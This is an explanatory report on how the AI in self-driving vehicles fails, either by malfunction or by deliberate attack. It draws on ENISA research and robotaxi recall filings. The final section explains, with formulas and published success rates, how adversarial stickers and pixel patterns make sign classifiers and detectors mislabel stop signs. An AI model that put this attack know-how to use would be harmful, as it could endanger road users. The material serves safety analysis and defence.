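# Malfunction and Deliberate Interference: Threat Models for the AI in Self-Driving Vehicles

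## What does the AI in a self-driving car do, and what separates a malfunction from an attack?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Robotics researchers had cars driving themselves in controlled settings in the 1980s, but ordinary streets were too varied for the software of the time. That began to change in the 2010s with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns from patterns in large collections of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

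An AI component is a part of the driving system whose behaviour developers trained from data, such as the classifier that recognises traffic signs. Its outputs can be wrong because of a malfunction, meaning a harmful failure that nobody intended, or because of deliberate interference, where a person acts to make the vehicle drive incorrectly. A bystander may not be able to tell which has happened, because either can make a car drive past a stop sign without stopping.

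### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov et al., 2021), a joint report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the software between such a car's sensors and pedals as a pipeline in which each stage's output feeds the next.

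The AI's work starts with data from sensors. Cameras record colour and texture out to about 100 metres, but they work badly in low light and bad weather and give poor estimates of distance. LiDAR, which builds a depth map from reflected laser light, reaches about 200 metres with high precision but records no colour. Radar works in rain and fog and measures how fast an object moves relative to the car, but it locates objects poorly from side to side and does badly with stationary ones. Software aligns the data from all these sensors, a step that engineers call data fusion. The sensors give overlapping evidence about a truck ahead, for example, but much less overlap for a stop sign, because LiDAR detects only a flat plate on a pole and only the camera detects the red paint and the four letters.

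Perception software then turns the raw data into a list of objects. For signs, it usually uses a convolutional neural network, a model that passes small filters, set by training, over the image to pick out edges, then shapes, then whole symbols. The last layer scores every class of sign, and the class with the highest score becomes the output. A plain classifier therefore always returns some class, whatever the image contains. These networks also compress the image as they process it, so a distant sign, which takes up little of the image, can be lost.

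A correct label can still be dangerous if it arrives late. From 100 metres out, the car reaches the sign in about seven seconds. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 48 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), which leaves some 50 metres, or under four seconds, for recognition. If the correct label arrives only at 30 metres, the car has to brake at 3.2 m/s². At 15 metres it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

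Object detection draws a box around each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and labels it. Tracking software gives each box an identifier that is meant to stay with the same object from frame to frame, and estimates the object's heading and velocity from its change in position. Radar measures relative motion more directly. Localisation estimates the car's own position by combining satellite navigation, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and a comparison of camera and LiDAR data with a stored map. If the position estimate is accurate, the map may provide the distance to the stop line and perhaps a record that a stop sign should be there.

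Prediction forecasts what other road users are about to do, such as whether the van on the crossing road will keep coming. The route is already set, much as in a satnav, so planning chooses a sequence of manoeuvres (stop before the line, check the crossing traffic, wait, go) and a path of points that the car can physically follow. Control software works the steering, accelerator and brakes, repeatedly comparing the result with the target and correcting the difference.

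Not all of this is AI in the sense above. A 2021 survey by Dede and colleagues found machine learning mostly in perception. Sign recognition and object detection relied almost entirely on neural networks, and prediction was moving towards them. Localisation still leaned on older robotics techniques, and route planning on ordinary shortest-path algorithms. Commercial cars did not yet use learned models for motion planning or control, partly because engineers can write a safety rule into a conventional planner but have to establish that a learned one has picked it up in training. The survey is five years old and manufacturers publish little about what their cars run, so it is probably best read as a minimum for how much of driving is now learned.

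Dede and colleagues also described a trend towards end-to-end models, which merge several or all stages into one network. In the extreme case, the network takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. This is attractive because in a chain of separate modules, uncertainty at the start spreads and grows towards the end. But a fully merged model need not produce the label "stop sign" at any point, so if the car drives through the junction without stopping, investigators may have no intermediate output to check.

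### Levels, domains and the stopped car

How much a misread sign matters depends on who is supposed to catch the error. The engineering association SAE International sorts driving features into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual standard. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a human driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 feature still needs a person who can take over on request, a Level 4 feature needs nobody as long as set conditions are met, and a Level 5 feature has no such limits. One car can have features at different levels.

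Those set conditions are the operational design domain, which can include geography, time of day, weather and type of road. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The draft UN rules also use the concept. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers must describe conditions including geographic limits, road conditions, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. A manufacturer can exclude snow from the domain, but excluding sign tampering is much harder because it can happen on a mapped street on a clear day.

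When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a safe state that SAE International calls the minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition". At Level 3, the human may have to bring the vehicle to that state. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must do so alone, for example on backup power after the main supply fails. Depending on what has failed, stopping in the current lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to the depot can all qualify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a post on this concept with the word "ambiguous" in its title.

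Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 4 system falls back to a minimal risk condition when a system failure occurs, when the vehicle is about to leave its domain, or when a user asks. A "system failure" is a fault that stops the system from performing as designed. If the classifier confidently labels a stop sign as something else, none of these conditions seems to be met. No fault has registered and the car is inside its domain, so it keeps driving.

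### Intended and unintended

Dede and colleagues divide threats from AI into two groups. Intentional threats come from people who exploit weaknesses in AI and machine learning to cause harm. Unintentional threats are side effects of well-meant use, including unpredictable failures, poor design, and situations that the training data represented badly or left out. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) makes the same distinction between malfunctions in natural driving conditions and malfunctions caused by an adversary.

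Dede and colleagues distinguish safety from security but remark that "the same technical challenges underpin both", so that work on robustness benefits the two together. A learned classifier depends on statistical patterns in its training images, and its output becomes unreliable when the input strays from them. Snow covering part of a stop sign can cause this, and so can a sticker. In a test at the Joint Research Centre, a sticker on a stop sign led a recognition system to classify it as "End-of-speed-limit". Unlike the snow, which involves no one using knowledge of the model, the sticker is an adversarial example, an input that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

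The remark applies to the car's learned components, but only to a limited extent to the rest. A dead power supply and a stolen administrator password, for example, have no technical weakness in common. Even for learned models, the benefit is not automatic. Dede and colleagues themselves note that adversarial training, which adds attack images to the training data, protects against a limited set of attacks and reduces accuracy. A classifier trained this way can therefore be harder to fool but slightly less accurate under ordinary conditions.

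Unintentional failures also need to be divided further, because a broken radar and a badly trained detector need different repairs. A random hardware fault happens when a working part, such as a radar sensor or a computing module, stops working. Engineers can estimate how often parts fail, and they can fit a spare. A design error is a mistake in the software or its specification. It is present from release in every car running that version, and a second copy of the program doesn't help because it contains the same mistake.

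Another class of failure is functional insufficiency, in which nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. One example may be a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a car hit an overturned truck. According to preliminary evidence cited by the Joint Research Centre, the cameras may have registered the truck's white roof as an overexposed part of the scene. Most worries about AI in cars concern this class. Seen from inside the system, it is also the class that most resembles an attack, because the hardware passes its checks and the code runs as written.

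In borderline cases, the test is whether somebody meant the vehicle to go wrong, regardless of how bad the outcome was or how clever the method. Mud on a stop sign is plainly unintentional. Graffiti on the sign is deliberate, but the person who painted it was not trying to affect vehicles. If a car then misses the sign, that is a functional insufficiency, because roads contain graffiti and the system should cope with it. A prankster who puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi to make it stop may wish nobody any harm, but this is still deliberate interference because the prankster meant the car to misbehave.

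This test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because an image doesn't show an investigator whether mud, graffiti or a sticker was meant to interfere with the AI. The distinction still matters because the industry uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for unintended failures and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for attacks.

### What a threat model contains

A malfunction can be described by its causes and frequency, but interference is someone's deliberate act. A threat model describes what that person wants, knows and can reach, what means they have, and what harm could follow.

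An attacker might want to cause a collision, collect a ransom, block a street or amuse themselves. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internal parameters and sometimes its training data, while a black-box attacker can only observe outputs or submit inputs and see the results. Dede and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing which family of models the car uses. Limited knowledge doesn't rule out an attack, because an adversarial example built against one model often works on a similar one.

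Access may be the most informative item. Someone on the pavement can change the input to a finished model, which is called evasion. Someone who can reach the training data or the training process can corrupt the model itself, which is called poisoning. Dede and colleagues work through hypothetical scenarios and rate how far each would spread. An altered sign scores low because it affects only the cars that pass it. Malicious software sent from a manufacturer's update server scores high because it could reach the whole fleet at once. Means covers money, skill, and equipment, which might be a felt-tip pen or a radio transmitter.

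Similar markings on a stop sign can call for quite different threat models, depending on who made them. A bored teenager with a pen knows nothing about the classifier and isn't targeting a particular car, so a sensible defence is a classifier that tolerates scribbles. Someone who wants one make of car to run one particular sign has studied that make, can test designs beforehand, and will try another if the first fails.

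Attacks also differ in which property of the system they target. Integrity means that the outputs are correct, and availability means that the system keeps working. In satellite navigation, jamming attacks availability by drowning out the true signal, so the receiver can't report a position. Spoofing attacks integrity by feeding the receiver a false signal, which makes it report a wrong position with no sign of trouble.

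For a Level 4 car, the distinction between a lost signal and a false one matters in practice. A lost signal is noticeable and can send the car to its minimal risk condition, while a false one may go unnoticed and trigger no such response. Attacks on availability can still cause harm, because if the attacker wants the car to stop in a live traffic lane, the safety response may stop it there.

For each function, the table gives one way a malfunction and one way an attack can lead to the same wrong output. The snow, the overhanging bush and the reflected satellite signals are examples from Dede and colleagues.

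| Driving function | Wrong output | Unintended route | Deliberate route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | Stop sign missed or misread | Snow hides part of the sign | Someone adds a sticker designed to mislead the classifier |
| Object detection | Truck missing from the list of obstacles | A white roof blends into an overexposed scene | Someone blinds the LiDAR with light |
| Speed estimation | Wrong speed for the car ahead | The tracker swaps two vehicles between frames | Someone sends false echoes to the radar |
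| Localisation | Position off by some metres | Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings | Someone broadcasts false satellite signals |
| Prediction | Wrong forecast of another vehicle's path | A driver makes a manoeuvre that is rare in the training data | A driver moves in a way chosen to mislead the forecast |
| Planning | Needless stop | A bush overhangs the edge of the road | Someone puts a cone on the bonnet |
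| Control | Braking command never takes effect | A computing module fails | Someone inside the car's network replaces the command |

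## How do these functions fail when nobody is attacking?

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, this applies even when the company has already repaired every car by wireless update. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall is therefore mostly the company's report of what the cars did wrong, how many ran the software and what has changed. Because the company writes the filing itself, these records are probably more reliable for dates and counts than for causes.

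Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and its rival Zoox filed at least ten recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Neither company attributed any of them to a broken part. Most involved weaknesses that had been in the cars for months before a particular scene exposed them. A few failures, in these filings and elsewhere, began suddenly with a software update, a lost service or a chip fault.

### Closed lanes and hidden officers

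Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed 13 entries into closed freeway sections the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones planned by road authorities. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes under construction. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, some running software that dated back to March 2022.

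Waymo attributed the failure to not recognising the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better detector may fix the first problem, which is an error in perception, but it won't help if the car detects the cones and the planner ranks another hazard as worse. Waymo's update addressed both problems and also made the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. The company resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

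The problem came back in the autumn. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the department cited two incidents. In one, three robotaxis entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a robotaxi tried to pass police cars deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Both happened after the corrective work that followed the May incidents.

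Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filings, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and puts the number of vehicles covered at 4,488. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt, nothing was hit, and it was still working on a remedy.

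The useful failure rate is the share of closures the cars encountered that they handled wrongly, and Waymo hasn't published it. Comparing the eleven incidents with the company's more than half a million weekly trips is misleading because that figure is for surface streets. Freeway miles would also be the wrong denominator.

The other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped on an officer's signal at a junction on 8 May 2026. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, may describe the same event. The collision in that report happened in Austin the same month, at 8 mph, while police were directing traffic,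 and no injuries were reported. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

The car had no lasting record of the instruction. A human driver knows that "stop" still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Software has to store the instruction until something cancels it, and a system that replans from the current view will tend to lose it.

Zoox reported a related problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles. Below 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots right next to the car. In San Francisco, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, though it didn't touch the rider.

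### Smoke, water and darkness

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke from a fire that emergency crews hadn't yet coned off. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and said it knew of no other such event. It released new software on 15 July.

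In a letter to developers that month, NHTSA said it had recorded several cases of driverless cars driving into emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they are rare "edge cases". That seems right, since fires are rare on any one street but not for a fleet that drives all day in a large city.

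Unlike smoke, which hid the scene from the car, water on the road caused trouble even when the car detected it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Its cars still entered flooded streets, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas as a result.

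Objects can also be hard to see in clear weather. NBC Washington reported that between 2022 and 2024 Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with objects such as gates and chains strung across the road, and that the company recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. A thin chain fills few pixels in a camera image and returns few laser points.

Object detectors perform worse on degraded images, and laboratory tests have measured by how much. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) added artificial snow, fog, blur and noise to standard test images, and the performance of ordinary detectors fell to between 30 and 60% of its original level. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong et al., 2023) tested 24 models that locate objects in three dimensions against 27 kinds of degradation. Models that used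 only cameras performed much worse on degraded images, while those that combined cameras with LiDAR were less affected. Most of the degradation in both studies was synthetic, and neither measured whether a car would have crashed.

Crash data show a system-level effect. Jessica Cicchino (2022) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with it hit pedestrians at a 27% lower rate overall, but she found no difference on dark roads without street lighting. These were ordinary cars with driver assistance. Robotaxis carry more sensors, so the figure doesn't apply directly to them.

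### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

Each stage of the pipeline normally uses the previous stage's output without checking it, so a small error can become a large one even if no single stage does anything absurd.

Zoox's recall of May 2025 shows how an overconfident prediction can cause a crash. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, its software could predict with unwarranted confidence that the car would keep coming. The planner then chose a path based on this forecast, and above 40 mph there was too little time left to correct it. An empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April in this way, without injuries. The planner had no reason to slow down because the forecast put nearly all the probability on one outcome. Had it put, say, 60%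 on "continues" and 40% on "stops", the planner could have slowed to keep both options open.

The most serious case of this kind happened on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, so she was some 110 metres away. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 30 metres.

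The car didn't stop for Ms Herzberg because its software kept reclassifying her, first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions when predicting her path, so it had no measured motion to work from. By default, it assumed that an unknown object stood still and that a vehicle would follow its lane. She was walking steadily towards the car's path, but the system kept returning to these assumptions and predicting that she would stay out of it.

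The system did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because its engineers worried about false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. All the software faults described here existed before that night, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the human safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, to watch the road.

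The false alarms that worried Uber's engineers are a real problem known as phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Complaints are unverified, and many drivers never file one, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Engineers have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle is enough to brake. Requiring too little makes the car brake for shadows, and the driver behind may run into it, but requiring too much makes it brake late for a person.

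Phantom braking can also start suddenly after a software update. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to its driver-assistance software disrupted communication between two chips in the car's computer. The neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently and produced false speeds for nearby vehicles, which triggered collision warnings and emergency braking. Cars can also cross lane lines needlessly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 Zoox vehicles that did so at or near junctions.

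### The school-bus update

Waymo's failure around school buses also began with an update. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars would stop correctly and then drive off too early.

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. The priority-vehicle rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, so this was a design error introduced by the change in prediction.

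NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

School districts counted more than Waymo did. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 illegal passes in Austin and nine in Atlanta. The counts differ partly because Waymo counted citations it had traced to this one behaviour, while the districts counted violations that their bus cameras recorded. Atlanta's count also starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release, so that release can't have caused any of the nine that happened before August.

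The Austin violations continued after the correction. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after the remedy date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to find out what caused these later incidents. The correction may have been incomplete, or the same behaviour may have another cause that Waymo hadn't found. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police may not cite every violation.

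Harm near a school isn't by itself evidence of a malfunction. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is correct, perception worked. The open question for NHTSA is whether the car should have been going 17 mph near a school at that hour, with children and a crossing guard nearby.

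### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and a preliminary investigation counted more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some passengers stayed inside because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard reported that the cause was still under investigation and that, by local accounts, some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

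*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) a hundred days after the stoppage, attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped each car where it was. The article cites no source for this explanation, and nothing the police published confirms it or would let an outsider tell a fault from an attack. The article also mentions several rear-end collisions, which is compatible with the police report of no injuries.

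There must have been a shared cause. If each car independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given hour, the expected number of breakdowns among 100 cars would be 0.1, and the chance of all 100 failing in the same hour would be 1 in 10^300. When a fleet stops at once, investigators should look for something the cars share, such as a server, a software version or a mobile network.

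If the press account is right, the cars may have done what their designers intended. Stopping in lane can be an acceptable minimal risk condition for one car on a quiet street. A hundred cars stopping at once on a city's main roads are a hazard and block the people coming to help. China's draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require cars to cope on their own when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. In July, most of the Wuhan fleet was still parked under covers.

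A milder version occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights and many Waymo cars stalled. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request for confirmation before it goes, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the cars had to wait in the road for an answer.

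A surge in requests can block a junction even when every car and employee is working properly. If 40 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only 20, for example, 200 requests will be unanswered after ten minutes, and a car that asks then will wait another ten. The stoppage is sudden, but there were already too few staff to handle such a surge.

### A single wrong bit

Hardware can fail suddenly in a single car. The car can usually detect a dead radar or a computer that has lost power. A random bit flip is harder to detect. Computers store numbers as ones and zeros, and a stray particle, for example from cosmic radiation, can turn a one into a zero in a memory cell or circuit. This does not damage the chip, which keeps running with a wrong number.

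The harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 hold the fraction. Flipping the last fraction bit of a network weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too small to notice. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. When the network multiplies its input by that weight, the result far outweighs the thousands of ordinary values it is added to, and the final layer may then pick a class unrelated to the image.

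Chips for neural networks often use 8-bit whole numbers, which limits the damage from a flipped bit because the worst flip moves a value by 128 steps on a scale of 256. The damage also depends on where the error is. A wrong intermediate result is gone by the next camera frame, but a wrong weight in memory affects every frame until the system reloads the model or error-correcting memory repairs it.

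Researchers measure the effect by fault injection, deliberately flipping bits in a test system and recording what happens. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues (2019) did this with 19 image-classification networks. In most of them, they found at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of the network's accuracy. They estimated that 40 to 50% of all weights had some bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%. They were mainly concerned with flips induced by an attacker, but a particle that flipped the same bit would have the same effect.

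A wrong output from a network doesn't necessarily cause a crash. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha and colleagues (2019) injected random faults into two complete driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu, for several weeks and found none that endangered the car, although a guided search did find such faults. A single bad frame has little effect because the tracker still has the earlier frames, the planner recalculates several times a second, and a two-tonne car barely changes course in a tenth of a second. To cause a crash, a random bit flip has to hit a sensitive bit when the car has no safety margin left, for example just as a pedestrian steps out.

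## How can traffic sign recognition be made to fail on purpose?

An attacker can calculate where a sign recognition model is sensitive, using the same mathematics that engineers use to train it, whereas a random bit flip endangers a car only if it lands in a sensitive place at a bad moment. Dede and colleagues give the example of a school bus photograph that a widely used image classifier labelled "guacamole" with 98% confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice.

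### The smallest change that works

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The model f turns this list into a label. During training, engineers use a loss function, J, to measure how far the output is from the correct label, y. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the correct label is "stop sign" and the model gives it a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.05. If the model gives it 1%, the loss is 4.6.

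Training adjusts the model's parameters until the loss is low. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image until the loss is high. If δ is the change to the image, the attacker's problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The symbol ‖δ‖ means the size of the change. It can be the largest change to any one pixel, the average change, or the number of pixels that differ. The condition is awkward to work with because a label flips abruptly, which gives a search method nothing to follow. Researchers therefore usually put the loss in its place, because the loss changes smoothly:

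maximise J(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖

λ sets the penalty for larger, more visible changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, y*, instead minimises λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*), which pulls the output towards y*.

To solve this, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ. It contains one number for each value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The simplest method takes a single step:

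x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Every value in the image changes by the same small amount, ε, increasing where the gradient is positive and decreasing where it is negative. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Such a small step can have a large effect because an image has so many values, about 150,000 for a colour image 224 pixels square. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average slope of the loss is 0.005, and ε is 0.01. Changing each value then adds only 0.00005 to the loss on average, but every change raises it, so the total rise is about 7.5. That lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to roughly 0.05%.

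Suppose that camera noise changes every value by the same 0.01, up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, so the loss typically moves by about 0.02 and the probability by about two percentage points. These figures are only illustrative, because real networks are only roughly linear even over small changes. But the cancellation explains why random damage has much less effect than a calculated pattern of the same size. Dirt, for example, usually has to cover a good part of a sign before it causes an error.

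Calculating the pattern requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. Black-box attackers can calculate a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target model.

### Making the pattern survive the street

A pattern calculated for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. As a car approaches, the sign grows and tilts in the image, and the light changes. The printed colours also don't quite match the calculated ones. Attackers usually deal with this by optimising the pattern over many views at once.

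Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with photographs of road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, to which they added artificial crops and changes of brightness. Slightly simplified, their problem was:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here xᵢ is one view of the sign. M is a mask that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. Tᵢ shrinks, turns or shifts the pattern to match the view. The full version also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

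For example, suppose that a sign's label flips when the loss rises by at least 3, and that an attacker tests two patterns over ten views. The first pattern raises the loss by 8 in one view and has no effect in the others, for an average of 0.8. The second raises it by 4 in every view, for an average of 4. An attacker who optimised only for the first pattern's best view would choose that pattern, even though it fails in the other nine. Averaging over all ten views favours the second pattern because it works in every view.

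A camera some distance away can't pick up a faint pattern, so Eykholt and colleagues made theirs visible to people but shaped it like graffiti, which most drivers ignore. Their paper shows a photograph of a real vandalised stop sign next to one of their own, and a passer-by would have little reason to suspect either.

### Hiding, creating and changing signs

An attacker can pursue three aims. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there, and a misclassification attack makes it assign a real sign to the wrong class. The table compares each attack with an innocent cause and with a crude method that doesn't target the AI.

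| Attack | Possible effect on the car | Unintended twin | Crude deliberate equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign | Drives through a junction without stopping | The sign is faded or overgrown, or the sun is behind it | Remove or cover the sign |
| Creating a false sign | Brakes for no reason | A billboard or van carries a picture of a sign | Put up a counterfeit sign |
| Changing the class | Adopts the wrong speed limit | Dirt or peeling paint obscures a digit | Repaint a digit |

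### Stickers on real signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested whether altered stop signs would be misclassified. They trained one classifier on American signs and another on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. The classifiers were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed the signs with a smartphone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

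Black and white stickers made the American classifier output "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the video frames. A similar design made the German classifier output "speed limit 80" from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames. Stickers that imitated ordinary graffiti worked from only 10 of 15 positions. The classifiers labelled signs without stickers correctly in the same tests, so the stickers caused the errors.

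It is easy to read too much into these numbers. The false label sometimes led only narrowly. From five feet and slightly to one side, the American classifier gave the false speed limit 39% confidence and "stop" 30%, and a car that ignored uncertain readings might have discarded that result. The researchers also had full knowledge of both models and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With looser automatic crops, the rate for the intended wrong label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, although they still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

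The cropping matters because a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. A detector searches the whole scene, at many sizes and positions, so a pattern that fools a classifier on a cropped image may not fool a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection in reply to the sticker work. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector without cropping.

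In a 2021 report for ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, Dede and colleagues briefly demonstrated attacks on a detector they had trained on German road scenes. The detector came from the YOLO family, a popular type that finds and labels objects in one pass. The first attack slightly changed pixels across a whole image that contained two signs, and the detector reported more than 100 with high confidence. This attack mostly threatens availability, because the extra detections could slow the system down or lead the car to ignore the real signs. It is also unlikely to be carried out from the roadside, since it assumes that the attacker has already installed malicious software in the car's computer.

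The second attack could change only a small patch of one sign, as a sticker would. The detector still located the "keep right" sign correctly but labelled it "priority road". A plausible error like this is harder to notice than 100 imaginary signs. Both results come from altered images in a dataset. Nobody printed the patch or drove past it, so the test shows that the model was vulnerable but gives little evidence about the risk on a road.

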